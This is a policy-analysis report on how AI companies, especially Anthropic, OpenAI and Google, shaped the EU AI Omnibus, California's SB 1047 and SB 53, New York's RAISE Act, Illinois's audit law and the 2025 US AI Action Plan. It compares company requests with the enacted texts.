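One of the groups' comparisons, on a separate Omnibus proposal about data protection, shows a similar idea in different wording. In August 2025, Google asked the German government to let companies refuse people's requests for their own data if answering would take "disproportionate effort". Germany supported limits on such requests, and the Commission proposed letting companies refuse people who "abuse" the right. If Google's paper influenced the proposal, the Commission did not adopt its wording, and it made refusal depend on why the person is asking rather than on how much effort answering would take.

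Legislators also changed the AI proposal in ways that added to companies' duties. They banned AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The Commission had wanted to shift the duty to promote staff knowledge of AI from companies to governments. The final law leaves it with companies, but they only have to support their staff's learning, not guarantee a particular level of knowledge. For systems already on the market, legislators cut the Commission's proposed grace period for marking AI-generated content from six months to four.

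The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power under the 2024 Act to give a code of practice general validity across the EU. The Commission might have used this power to extend the Code to developers that had refused to sign, but it proposed giving the power up, and legislators agreed. Signing the Code also brings only a limited legal benefit, because a company that follows it is not presumed to comply with the law, as it would be if it followed an official EU standard.

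Parliament approved the AI part of the Omnibus on June 16, 2026, by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). It entered into force on July 27. Critics disagree about how much it did for industry. The two campaign groups had called the original package an "unprecedented attack" on digital rights. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the final changes "more cosmetic than real" because they mostly bought time.

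The delay does not cover the duties for general-purpose models. Those duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2, 2026. The ban on sexual images took effect on December 2, 2026, the day the grace period for marking AI-generated content ended. The data protection proposal is being considered separately, and Parliament was still working on it when negotiators settled the AI part in May, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*.

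## California's AI safety bills and the states that copied them

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, has taken two AI safety bills through the California legislature. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later. Anthropic worked to change both. Anyone can compare Anthropic's letter on SB 1047 with the bill's text before the letter and three weeks after it. New York then copied long stretches of SB 53, and Illinois used it as a model.

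### Anthropic's letter on SB 1047

SB 1047 would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold from Biden's executive order. Developers would have had to adopt a safety and security protocol, a plan for testing each model and keeping it from causing mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. By July 2024 the bill also required "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause a catastrophe. It let the state sue for large penalties before any harm occurred, and it created an agency, the Frontier Model Division, to write guidance. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee had proposed outside audits starting in 2028.

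On July 23, Anthropic (2024) wrote to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee and copied Wiener. The company did not support the bill as written but promised to if legislators made all the changes it listed. It did not object to the protocols, which it called "broadly similar in spirit" to its own Responsible Scaling Policy and its rivals' frameworks. Wiener's bill thus resembled company practice before Anthropic asked for any amendments.

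Anthropic objected mainly to the enforcement. It argued that AI safety was too new a field for a state agency to know which precautions worked. Its own policy had taken months to write, and staff found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. Anthropic wanted companies to write and publish their own protocols, and to share liability if a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe. This would reward companies for finding out what works. But the threat of liability is weakest for the worst disasters, because a company can't pay damages that exceed what it owns.

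The committee passed an amended bill on August 15. The table compares twelve of Anthropic's requests with the changes listed in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which Calvin wrote for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group. The last three rows rely on a letter that Anthropic sent Newsom on August 21.

| Anthropic's request, July 2024 | Amended bill, August 2024 | Result |
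|---|---|---|
| Before any harm, enforce only against missing protocols, false statements and imminent catastrophic risks | Civil penalties only for violations that cause harm or imminent risk, but the attorney general can still seek court orders earlier | Partly adopted |
| Make the quality of a protocol a factor in judging "reasonable care" | "Reasonable care" replaces "reasonable assurance", and the quality of the protocol is a factor | Adopted |
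| Abolish the Frontier Model Division and let an existing agency raise the threshold | Division abolished, but the existing agency also issues safety guidance and binding rules for auditors | Partly adopted |
| Publish redacted protocols instead of filing them with the state | Companies publish them, and the attorney general can see the full text | Partly adopted |
| Drop the rule on uniform prices for computing and models | Dropped | Adopted |
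| Remove references to perjury and criminal penalties | Perjury penalty removed | Adopted |
| Don't require full details of tests before training starts | Details required before release instead | Adopted |
| Exempt anyone who adapts an existing model for less than $10 million or 10% of its original cost, whichever is greater | Exemption below $10 million | Partly adopted |
| Replace deletion of a dangerous model with secure storage | Bill no longer names deletion as a remedy | Partly adopted |
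| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident instead of 72 hours | No change | Refused |
| Drop identity checks on large cloud customers | No change | Refused |
| Limit whistleblower protection to reports about the protocol | Protection stays broad | Refused |

Legislators adopted four of the twelve requests in full and five in part. This fits Amodei's estimate in the August letter that the new bill was "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill".

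The phrase "reasonable care" alone is weak evidence of borrowing, because it is the usual standard in negligence law and many lawyers would have suggested it. The rule that a good protocol counts towards reasonable care is more distinctive, and Anthropic had proposed it three weeks earlier. Wiener was probably responding to other critics too, because the amended bill limited penalties in one respect more than Anthropic had asked. Anthropic would have let the state punish a company for lying about its protocol even if nobody was in danger, but by Calvin's account the bill allowed civil penalties only where there was harm or imminent risk. Calvin also attributes the end of the pricing rule to feedback from both start-ups and larger companies.

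Wiener acknowledged Anthropic's part, saying he had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments" and had addressed "the core concerns expressed by Anthropic and many others in the industry" (Zeff, 2024, *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*). The evidence of Anthropic's influence on SB 1047 includes a dated request, drafts from before and after that request, and a statement from the bill's author. It is less clear which changes Wiener would have made without Anthropic.

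In a December 2026 post on X, translated into Chinese in 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), Amodei described how the letter came about. He recalled spending many hours a day on the bill for several weeks while running a company of 500 people. He read the text repeatedly, asked other companies about their concerns, and studied how laws worked in other industries. He then wrote several alternative designs for the bill and discussed them with Wiener's team. Anthropic's lawyers turned one design into formal language, and Amodei wrote most of the July letter, although the company's state policy lead signed it.

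He gave this account more than two years later, in reply to a critic of Anthropic's lobbying, so he had reason to present the lobbying favorably. But the letter and Wiener's statement support his main points. If the account is accurate, the chief executive of a company the bill would have regulated helped redesign the bill before the committee received any letter.

### The veto

Anthropic's rivals remained opposed. *California A.I. Bill Is Amended; Vote Is Expected by End of August* describes Wiener's concessions as an effort to appease critics such as OpenAI, Meta and Google. According to *California SB 1047 AI safety bill passed state assembly*, opponents argued that the bill focused too much on catastrophes and could hurt small developers who release their models openly. The state Chamber of Commerce and two Democratic members of Congress, Nancy Pelosi and Zoe Lofgren, also opposed the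 bill. The San Francisco Public Press, a nonprofit news organization, reported that 165 companies and organizations registered opposition.

Amodei believed at the time that Newsom would almost certainly veto the bill unless at least one large AI company supported it or stayed neutral, and he did not count Anthropic as large. He says Anthropic tried to soften the industry's opposition and nearly succeeded, but the other companies decided that even the amended bill was too strict. He also says an investor threatened Anthropic to try to get it to oppose the bill outright.

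Anthropic gave the bill lukewarm support in August, telling Newsom that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that the company was not certain of this. Anthropic still worried about the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm occurred, and about how the state might use its new authority over auditors. Amodei says he also phoned the governor to repeat the company's position.

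Newsom vetoed the bill. According to Linklaters' *A delicate balance*, he agreed with Senator Scott Wiener that California needed safety protocols but said regulation had to be based on evidence and science. He also asked leading AI researchers to advise the state. Wiener called the veto "a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations" in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*.

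Amodei still thinks the original bill never had a chance and that AI safety advocates helped unite the industry against regulation by pushing for too much. His first claim is plausible, since even a much weaker version was vetoed. But Wiener also gained little from his concessions. He gave up the new agency and most of the early penalties, and most large developers still opposed the bill.

### SB 53 and its sources

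SB 53 dropped the earlier bill's liability provisions and relied on disclosure. It requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and protect some whistleblowers. CPO Magazine notes that under EU rules developers show such frameworks only to regulators, while California makes them public. The framework must cover catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

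The law covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, but its full duties apply only above a certain revenue. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, an earlier version of the bill had no revenue threshold. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee added one of $100 million a year to avoid burdening small start-ups. *California lawmakers pass AI safety bill SB 53* reports that a late amendment raised it to $500 million and that developers below that level have to disclose only general information about safety. The San Francisco Public Press found that, in practice, the law covered five companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI.

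On July 9, 2025, Senator Scott Wiener announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that he was expanding SB 53 to draw on the recommendations Newsom's expert group had published in June. He also adopted the group's motto, "trust, but verify". The group had recommended that companies disclose more about safety, that outside experts audit them, and that the law protect contractors as well as employees who raise concerns.

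Anthropic made a similar case for disclosure that summer, mainly to Congress. In a June opinion article for The New York Times, Amodei called a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws "too blunt," according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* (2025). He wanted a federal transparency standard instead. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reports that he proposed turning practices like Anthropic's own into law and allowing states to pass narrow disclosure rules until Congress acted.

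In July, Anthropic published a fuller proposal. It would require the largest developers to write a framework for assessing and reducing severe risks, publish it with sensitive parts removed, and publish a report on each new model. It would also make it illegal for them to lie about following their framework. SB 53 has all of these elements. But Anthropic published its proposal in the same week that Wiener announced his expanded bill, so Wiener's staff could hardly have worked from the published version. The ideas also predated the proposal. Anthropic had asked for published protocols and a rule against lying about them in its 2024 letter to the legislature, and Newsom's experts had just endorsed more disclosure.

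The proposal also suggested exempting companies with revenue below about $100 million, the same figure the Assembly committee added that month. The match is weak evidence of borrowing, because $100 million is a round number and SB 1047 had already used it for training costs.

Amodei's account is more informative about Anthropic's role in SB 53 than the law's wording is. He wrote in 2026 that Anthropic had produced an earlier, stronger draft, which became one of the inputs to the bill. Wiener's office said only that the company had given "technical assistance", which could mean anything from answering questions to writing clauses. The draft does not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot tell how much of it is in the law.

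SB 53 is closer than SB 1047 to some of Anthropic's 2024 requests. Anthropic had asked for 15 days to report safety incidents, which SB 53 allows. It had wanted to leave contractors out of the whistleblower rules, and SB 53 protects only employees. It had also asked for an exemption for military and intelligence operations, and SB 53 exempts harm from "lawful activity of the federal government". The 15-day limit is the closest match, since legislators could have chosen many other periods. But nobody has shown that Anthropic repeated these requests in 2025, and other companies had similar reasons to make them.

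SB 53 left out the part of Anthropic's 2024 plan that would have made published frameworks matter most, which was a stronger incentive such as liability after a catastrophe. Anthropic wanted this because, as it had told Newsom, with transparency alone companies could "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face only public disapproval. A company can face penalties under SB 53 for breaking its own framework, but it still decides how demanding that framework is.

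One of the expert group's leaders, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has since agreed to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, according to Anthropic's website. The announcement came after Newsom signed SB 53, so it is not evidence that Anthropic influenced the group's report. Cuéllar has also continued to advise on the law. He co-wrote *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), which argues that how California carries out SB 53 will affect AI rules elsewhere.

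### What changed in the last weeks

SB 53 was at its strongest in July 2025, according to the San Francisco Public Press. The Assembly Appropriations Committee weakened it on August 29, and legislators made dozens more changes by September 5, a week before the Assembly's vote. The main ones were:

- **Fines.** The maximum fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- **Stolen models.** A July draft told companies to report any theft of model weights that could lead to safety risks. The final law requires a report only if someone is injured or killed.
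- **Audits.** Legislators deleted the requirement for outside audits, one of the expert group's main recommendations.
- **Whistleblowers.** Earlier drafts covered any employee, contractor, board member or officer. The final law covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsoring organizations, told the San Francisco Public Press that someone who steals a model's weights has full control of the model and can train away its safeguards, so the theft is dangerous long before anyone gets hurt.

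Legislators made the bill stricter late in the process by lowering the number of casualties in its definition of a catastrophe from 100 to 50, after Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, an Assembly member, told Wiener in a hearing that 100 seemed like a lot. Wiener's spokesman, Erik Mebust, said, "We had to pick a number."

Nobody in the Capitol has taken credit for the edits. Mebust said they came from discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. He confirmed that Wiener had talked to TechNet, a trade group for large technology companies. Wiener said he could not recall many of the details, and his staff said they were "unable to answer" questions about individual changes. When the San Francisco Public Press requested records, a Senate committee released letters to other committees but withheld correspondence with Wiener's office, as state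 law allows. In those letters, opponents objected strongly to the whistleblower provisions.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, another sponsoring group, explained the whistleblower change most directly. He said AI companies had pressed Wiener's team to consider the harm if insiders revealed trade secrets or caused bad publicity. Gandhi thought protecting too many people would let some of them treat companies unfairly. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, which had supported an early draft, objected that an employee would need a "crystal ball" to prove a problem was going to cause a catastrophe.

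Wiener defended the final bill as "very light touch". He told the legislature that if the state did nothing and something went badly wrong, the reaction could damage innovation far more. He later credited the bill's success to closer work with AI companies and Newsom's office, according to CPO Magazine. Amodei says Wiener had to compromise so that at least one large AI company besides Anthropic would support the bill or stay neutral. Consistent with this account, Google took no public position on the bill, and OpenAI wrote to Newsom without naming it, asking him to treat companies that met federal or European rules as complying with California's.

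The drafts of SB 53 show what changed and when, but not who proposed the changes. Anthropic endorsed the bill that September, the first large AI company to do so, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. The San Francisco Public Press found in state records that Anthropic spent $200,000 on lobbying over the bill. That spending shows how much Anthropic cared about the result, but not which clauses it wanted. The legislature passed the bill by large majorities, and Newsom signed it on September 29.

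### New York copies the text

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California's passed SB 53. Its sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores, deliberately made it stricter in places. The bill would have required companies to report stolen model weights even if no one had been hurt, and would have barred them from releasing a model that posed too great a danger. Of 79 letters to legislators about the bill, 73 supported it.

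In New York, the governor can wait until the end of the year to sign a bill, and can agree to sign on the condition that legislators amend it later. The details of those negotiations are not public. In December, Bloomberg Government's *NY's Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech* (2025) reported that Governor Kathy Hochul had proposed changes that closely mirrored California's law. City & State New York, as quoted by the San Francisco Public Press, reported that her draft replaced the entire bill with language "taken nearly verbatim from California SB 53".

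Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, and on January 8, 2026, the sponsors introduced the amendment she had negotiated. It was 455 lines long, more than twice as long as the law it would replace. The San Francisco Public Press found that the provisions taken from California matched the original text by about 95%.

| Subject | SB 53 before its last changes | SB 53 as signed | RAISE Act as passed | New York amendment |
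|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen model weights | Report if the theft could lead to safety risks | Report only after injury or death | Report if the theft increases the risk of severe harm | Report only after injury or death |
| Maximum fine | $10 million | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Companies with full duties | Revenue above $100 million | Revenue above $500 million | At least $100 million spent on training a model | Revenue above $500 million |

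New York changed its bill's treatment of stolen weights by copying 12 lines from California. Those lines included a late edit that nobody in Sacramento will explain, and it undid a clause that Gounardes had written to avoid the same gap. The amendment also copied California's exemption for lawful federal activity and removed the ban on releasing dangerous models. The sponsors kept their 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, the same deadline that Anthropic had asked California to extend in 2024.

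The amendment makes it clear that New York copied California, which Carvão and colleagues' scores could not show. Gounardes told the San Francisco Public Press that Hochul's office had insisted on California's approach. "We could not get them to see our point of view on ..." he said. He called the result a pragmatic compromise.

The evidence that companies influenced Hochul is good but less direct. OpenAI lobbied her to align the RAISE Act with SB 53, as did Leading the Future, a political action committee funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, and others. She then proposed aligning the two. Another group with money from Andreessen Horowitz spent more than $100,000 on digital advertisements in the weeks before her deadline, and Ron Conway, a major backer of Leading the Future, helped her raise campaign money.

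But supporters of AI regulation were courting Hochul too. Bores co-hosted a fundraiser that brought in nearly $250,000 for her reelection. A governor might also want her state's law to match California's even if no one lobbied her, since companies would then have one set of rules.

### Matching laws or stricter ones

OpenAI's approach gives companies much of what they would get from a single federal law. If every state adopts the same text, a developer can comply with all of them in the same way, which saves work and avoids conflicting duties. Each concession won in California can also spread to other states, so the first state's compromises matter much more. OpenAI took no position on SB 53 by name when it wrote to Newsom, but within months it was asking New York to match that law.

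In a post translated by 凤凰网科技, Amodei says Anthropic took a different approach. He says the company always regarded SB 53 as just a start, and that its passage allowed Anthropic to push for stronger bills in Florida, Louisiana, Massachusetts, Tennessee and Utah. He also claims a key role in Illinois's law, which he considers the strongest in the country.

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's AI safety law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that legislators modeled it on California's and New York's laws. They added a requirement that independent auditors examine developers' safety practices every year, according to *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026). California's expert group had recommended outside audits in 2025, and Wiener's bill had included them until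 its last weeks.

Amodei's claim about Illinois is harder to check than his account of SB 1047, because there is no public letter from Anthropic to compare with successive drafts. But the claim is consistent with Anthropic's public position. By mid-2026, the company was calling for mandatory testing and audits, and Amodei says it was the first large AI company to do so.

Critics of the Illinois law said it harms innovation and "picks winners" (Reed 2026, *Pritzker signs AI regulation critics say harms innovation, 'picks winners'*). Companies as rich as Anthropic can most easily afford an annual audit, so its support for audits is not purely a sacrifice. But its largest rivals can afford audits too, and some have resisted them in Massachusetts.

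A proposal in the Massachusetts Senate would make large developers hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months, three times as often as in Illinois. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that the proposal has put Anthropic at odds with other large technology companies. If the proposal becomes law, a developer that wanted to follow the same rules in every state would have to follow the strictest ones.

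Anthropic's position on letting states go further than federal law has changed. In his 2025 opinion article, Amodei accepted that a federal transparency standard could override state disclosure rules, and Anthropic's 2026 federal bill text also had a broad preemption clause. By December 2026, Amodei wanted federal law to be mainly a minimum that states could exceed.

On December 7, California legislator Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which builds on SB 53. In *RTFB*, a review of the new bills, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that AB 1 would bring SB 53 "closer to what it should have been in the first place". The same day, Josh Becker introduced SB 27, which would limit how much computing power companies use for AI research and development and make them wait before using a new model for that work. Amodei had called for a similar waiting period about a week earlier, but Becker's office had probably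 settled on the idea before then, since a week is very little time to draft a bill.

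## Company comments and the 2025 US AI Action Plan

In early 2025, the White House asked the public what a new federal AI policy should contain. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google submitted written comments, which are public and can be compared with the AI Action Plan that the White House published in July. The Trump administration granted many of the companies' requests, though mostly ones it already favored.

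### Ten thousand comments

Three days after returning to office, Donald Trump ordered his staff to write an AI action plan. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) took comments from February 6 to March 15. NITRD (2025), the federal coordination office that handled the comments, counted 10,068. About 755 came from companies, nonprofits, academics and other organizations, according to *AI in every home*, an analysis by IAPP, an association of privacy and AI governance professionals. More than 9,000 came from individuals, nearly all of whom warned that AI companies may infringe copyright when they train models.

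Just Security's *US AI Action Plan* lists think tanks, news publishers and business groups among the other respondents. The *FMF Response* (2025) gave frontier developers a second way to comment, because it came from the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit they support.

OpenAI's and Google's submissions include the same notice, presumably copied from the government's instructions, that lets the government reuse their contents in the plan "without attribution". The lack of any credit in the plan is therefore not evidence that officials took nothing from the companies' wording.

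Dean Ball, a policy adviser at OSTP, told Lawfare that leading the drafting of the plan was a large part of his job. He joined in mid-April, a month after the comments closed, and left in August to return to a think tank, according to MeriTalk's *Dean Ball Departs OSTP, Returns to FAI*. Three higher-ranking officials signed the plan: Michael Kratsios, the head of OSTP; David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI; and Marco Rubio, the acting national security adviser.

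### The requests beside the plan

Anthropic (2025) filed its submission on March 6. A week later Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, sent the company's proposals, and Google (2025) filed its response the same day. The table compares their main requests with the White House's *Winning the Race: America’s AI Action Plan* (2025). In the table, the H20 is a chip that Nvidia designed for sale to China, and fair use is the American legal doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent.

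| Subject | Company requests, March 2025 | Action Plan, July 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| State AI laws | OpenAI: protect companies that cooperate with the government from state rules on frontier model security. Google: override state laws on frontier models | Agencies should "limit funding" where a state's AI rules may hinder its use, but not interfere with "prudent laws" | Partly adopted, by other means |
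| Exports of American AI | OpenAI: sort countries into three tiers and win over as many as possible. Google: more official help for exports | Offer the "full AI technology stack" to every country willing to join an American alliance | Aim adopted, tiers dropped |
| Chip controls | Anthropic: restrict the H20 and fund enforcement. Google: "balanced" controls. OpenAI: end caps on computing power for friendly countries | Check where chips are, watch for smuggling, and control more parts of chipmaking machines | Stronger enforcement, but nothing on the H20 |
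| Testing of American models | Anthropic: keep the AI Safety Institute and test for national security risks. OpenAI and Google: voluntary tests | CAISI tests frontier models "in partnership with frontier AI developers" | Adopted, with no duty to take part |
| Testing of foreign models | OpenAI: look for "back doors or malign influence" | CAISI looks for "malign foreign influence" and "backdoors" | Adopted |
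| Energy permits | OpenAI: "categorical exclusions" from environmental review. Anthropic: faster permits, federal land and 50 gigawatts of new power by 2027. Google: reform of permits and power lines | New "Categorical Exclusions" for data centers, and federal land for data centers and power plants | Adopted, except the 50-gigawatt target |
| Copyright | OpenAI and Google: protect training on copyrighted works as fair use | Not mentioned | Ignored |

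### What the administration already wanted

The companies had the most success on energy, where the administration needed the least persuading. Trump declared a national energy emergency on his first day in office and created an energy council on February 14, before any of the three companies had filed comments. Anthropic began its proposals on energy by praising his action. Even the matching phrase about "categorical exclusions" uses the standard legal term for types of project that agencies can approve without a full environmental review. IAPP found that the White House went further on permits than commenters had suggested.

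Companies had also written their submissions to suit the administration. Washington Technology's *Inside industry’s wishlist for a new national AI strategy* (2025) reported that common themes matched the administration's known, pro-industry stance. OpenAI opened with a quotation from Trump's January order, and the plan's introduction contains seven consecutive words of that quotation, "human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security". Trump's order is the common source of the phrase, although a text-matching program would flag it as a match between the submission and the plan.

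A better test of influence is the set of requests that specifically served frontier developers and that the administration had not already taken up. Most of these requests failed. OpenAI had proposed that developers voluntarily share information and let the government test their models in return for protection from lawsuits and from state rules on frontier model security. The White House kept the voluntary testing but not the protection.

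OpenAI also wanted faster security approval for AI tools sold to federal agencies, which it said took 12 to 18 months. It suggested that a supplier might qualify partly by having its own model rank in the top 20 on a recognized test, a criterion that would have benefited OpenAI. Google asked for easier ways to challenge AI patents that the government had granted in error, and for help hiring experts from abroad. The plan includes none of these proposals.

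Testing is the main exception. Trump had revoked Biden's AI order, which the White House called "dangerous" in the plan, so it was uncertain whether the administration would keep a federal office for testing frontier models. Anthropic asked the administration to preserve the AI Safety Institute, while OpenAI suggested "reimagining" it. The Commerce Department renamed the institute CAISI in June, and the White House then gave it several tasks in the plan, including tests for cyberattack and weapons risks. All three developers had supported such testing by the government. But IAPP found that many other organizations also wanted NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, to keep a role, so the developers cannot take all the credit.

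Several of Anthropic's security proposals have close counterparts in the plan. Anthropic wanted the government to exchange threat intelligence with AI companies through channels "similar to Information Sharing and Analysis Centers", which banks, power companies and others already use to warn one another about attacks. The White House proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center for a different group, to spread warnings about AI security across critical infrastructure. Anthropic also asked for new security standards for the computer clusters that train and run models, and the White House proposed writing standards for high-security AI data centers with industry. The proposals share ideas more than wording, and existing security practice is an obvious common source for the information-sharing proposals.

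OpenAI's phrase about foreign models is a little more distinctive, because its comment and the Action Plan both pair back doors with malign influence and call for government testers to look for them. But American intelligence agencies had used the term "foreign malign influence" for years, and suspicion of Chinese models was widespread after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025.

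### Where the companies asked for opposite things

Anthropic wanted tighter controls on chip exports, and Google wanted lighter ones. Anthropic called Nvidia's H20 chip a loophole. The H20 was slower than the H100 for initial training but very good at generating text, which reinforcement learning requires. At the time, orders from middle-tier countries for up to 1,700 H100 chips, worth about $40 million, did not need review, and Anthropic wanted that limit lowered. Google complained that Biden's last export rule put a disproportionate burden on American cloud companies. American Action Forum's *The Forthcoming Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* reports that the US Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses across industries, also asked for balanced controls.

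The plan's wording on export controls is closer to Anthropic's, but Anthropic lost the decision it cared about most, on sales of the H20 chip to China. The White House wrote that America "must impose strong export controls on sensitive technologies" and promised in one heading to "plug loopholes", though the loophole described there concerns parts for chipmaking machines. It also wanted allies to adopt American controls, as Anthropic had proposed for countries at high risk of chip smuggling. The administration first restricted H20 sales to China, then reversed its decision shortly before it published the plan. In *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, Anthropic objected that the chip would make up for China's shortage of computing power. OpenAI had made a similar but vaguer point in March, when it suggested that controls on China could cover chips needed to run models at large scale.

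The plan and Anthropic's submission both use the phrase "in partnership with frontier AI developers" about national security tests, the closest match in the table. But Anthropic had also written that developers "should be required" to test their models if evidence showed critical risks to national security. OpenAI wanted cooperation to be "purely voluntary and optional", and Google asked for "voluntary technical evaluations". The White House kept testing voluntary, as OpenAI and Google had asked.

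Companies disagreed with the public about copyright more than they disagreed with one another. OpenAI warned that if Chinese developers had free access to data and American companies did not have fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over". Thousands of individuals wrote that AI training threatened people's creative work. The White House did not respond to either side in the plan, which in practice left the question to the courts. Trump was less neutral in his speech announcing the plan. According to IAPP, he said that copyright enforcement should not go so far as to inhibit innovation.

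The number of organizations backing a request was evidently a poor guide to whether it would get into the plan. IAPP lists two popular requests that the White House left out: a federal privacy law, which Google had wanted, and safeguards for high-risk uses of AI. Only a few organizations had prioritized fighting "woke AI", yet the White House made it a priority.

### Taking credit, and what comments can show

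On the day the plan came out, Anthropic wrote that many of the plan's recommendations "reflect" the company's submission. As one example, it said the White House would have its budget office address "resource constraints, procurement limitations, and programmatic obstacles" to federal use of AI. Those words come from Anthropic's March submission and do not appear in the plan. The plan does contain other measures to help agencies buy and use AI, so the mistake may be innocent, but it shows why a company's account of its own success needs checking against the official text.

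The public record shows that the companies' proposals reached the office that wrote the Action Plan, and that the proposals and the plan share many ideas and a few short phrases. It does not include successive drafts of the plan, or testimony from Ball or his colleagues about where particular passages came from. The evidence is therefore weaker than for SB 1047, where outsiders have both.

Research on public comments gives some idea of how often they matter. The most relevant study, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, examines the evidence that commenters supply, but not whether officials act on it. Four researchers at the University of Washington collected 13,698 comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information from 10 federal agencies. They kept 2,664 after removing short comments, unreadable files and copies from mass campaigns. The collection probably includes the longer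 Action Plan comments, because the researchers downloaded some of their material from NITRD.

They used a language model to pick out every source that a comment cited, and checked its accuracy against comments they had marked up by hand. They then compared six types of commenter, adjusting for comment length, and found that universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses, whose sources were mostly websites. OpenAI's Action Plan submission fits this pattern. It cites opinion surveys, a news story, company web pages and OpenAI's own publications, but no scientific papers.

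The researchers had expected businesses to cite their own work more than other commenters did, but found no reliable difference. Of the 779 commenters in this analysis, 38 accounted for 55% of all self-citations, and 13 of those 38 were civil society groups. But when businesses cited their own research, 64% of those citations were to papers that had not been peer reviewed, compared with 39% for universities.

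These results count against one theory of industry influence, that companies overwhelm officials with technical material nobody else can match. The researchers found little sign of this in comments alone, but they noted that AI companies have large advantages in lobbying, the media and congressional testimony. A company whose executives can meet officials may have less reason to put its best evidence in a public comment.

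*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* reviews other studies that look at influence more directly, and their findings conflict. Early work found little evidence that business comments carried extra weight. With better data, the political scientist Susan Webb Yackee and colleagues found that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, had a disproportionate effect on final rules. But in Love's study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, agencies made no change to the binding text in about two-thirds of the cases where they cited a comment. Agencies often cited comments from powerful groups in order to reject them, which gave the agencies a better record to defend in court.

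Those studies mainly concern formal rules, where the law requires an agency to consider the comments it receives. OSTP was writing an advisory plan, so it did not have to explain why it accepted or rejected a proposal, and the plan contains no replies to comments. Companies later had more chances to influence the details. In September 2025, OSTP asked which federal rules were hindering AI, as the White House had promised in the plan (Federal Register, 2025). The following month, another notice invited comments on the new program for exporting American AI (Federal Register, 2025).

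### From the plan to Executive Order 14365

The request to override state laws remained under discussion longer than the companies' other requests. In March, OpenAI complained of "781 and counting" AI bills in the states. As an example of the kind of law it wanted blocked, it cited SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed six months earlier. Google asked for federal legislation to prevent "a chaotic patchwork of state laws". That summer, the White House backed a failed attempt to put a moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill. IAPP said the plan's funding language took the same idea as far as possible without Congress.

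In its response to the plan, Anthropic shared the concern about a patchwork of state laws and repeated its call for a national disclosure standard. Unlike the other two, it opposed stopping the states from protecting their citizens if the federal government failed to act.

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department had 90 days to list "onerous" state laws, and states with listed laws would lose access to part of a federal broadband fund. He also directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws.

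The order's phrase "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" is weak evidence that its drafters borrowed from OpenAI or Google, because lobbyists in many industries have long used "patchwork" to argue against state laws. The Action Plan's influence on the order is clearer. Both documents use federal money to pressure the states and give the FCC a role, and neither OpenAI nor Google had requested either measure in March.

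Trump's order also differs from the companies' proposals in which laws it targets. OpenAI and Google had asked for relief from state laws on frontier models. The only state law the order describes is Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which Trump said might force AI models to give false answers. He also told the Commerce Department to look for laws that make developers disclose information in ways that violate the Constitution. The order does not name California's SB 53, but that law depends on disclosure, so its opponents could try to use this instruction against it.

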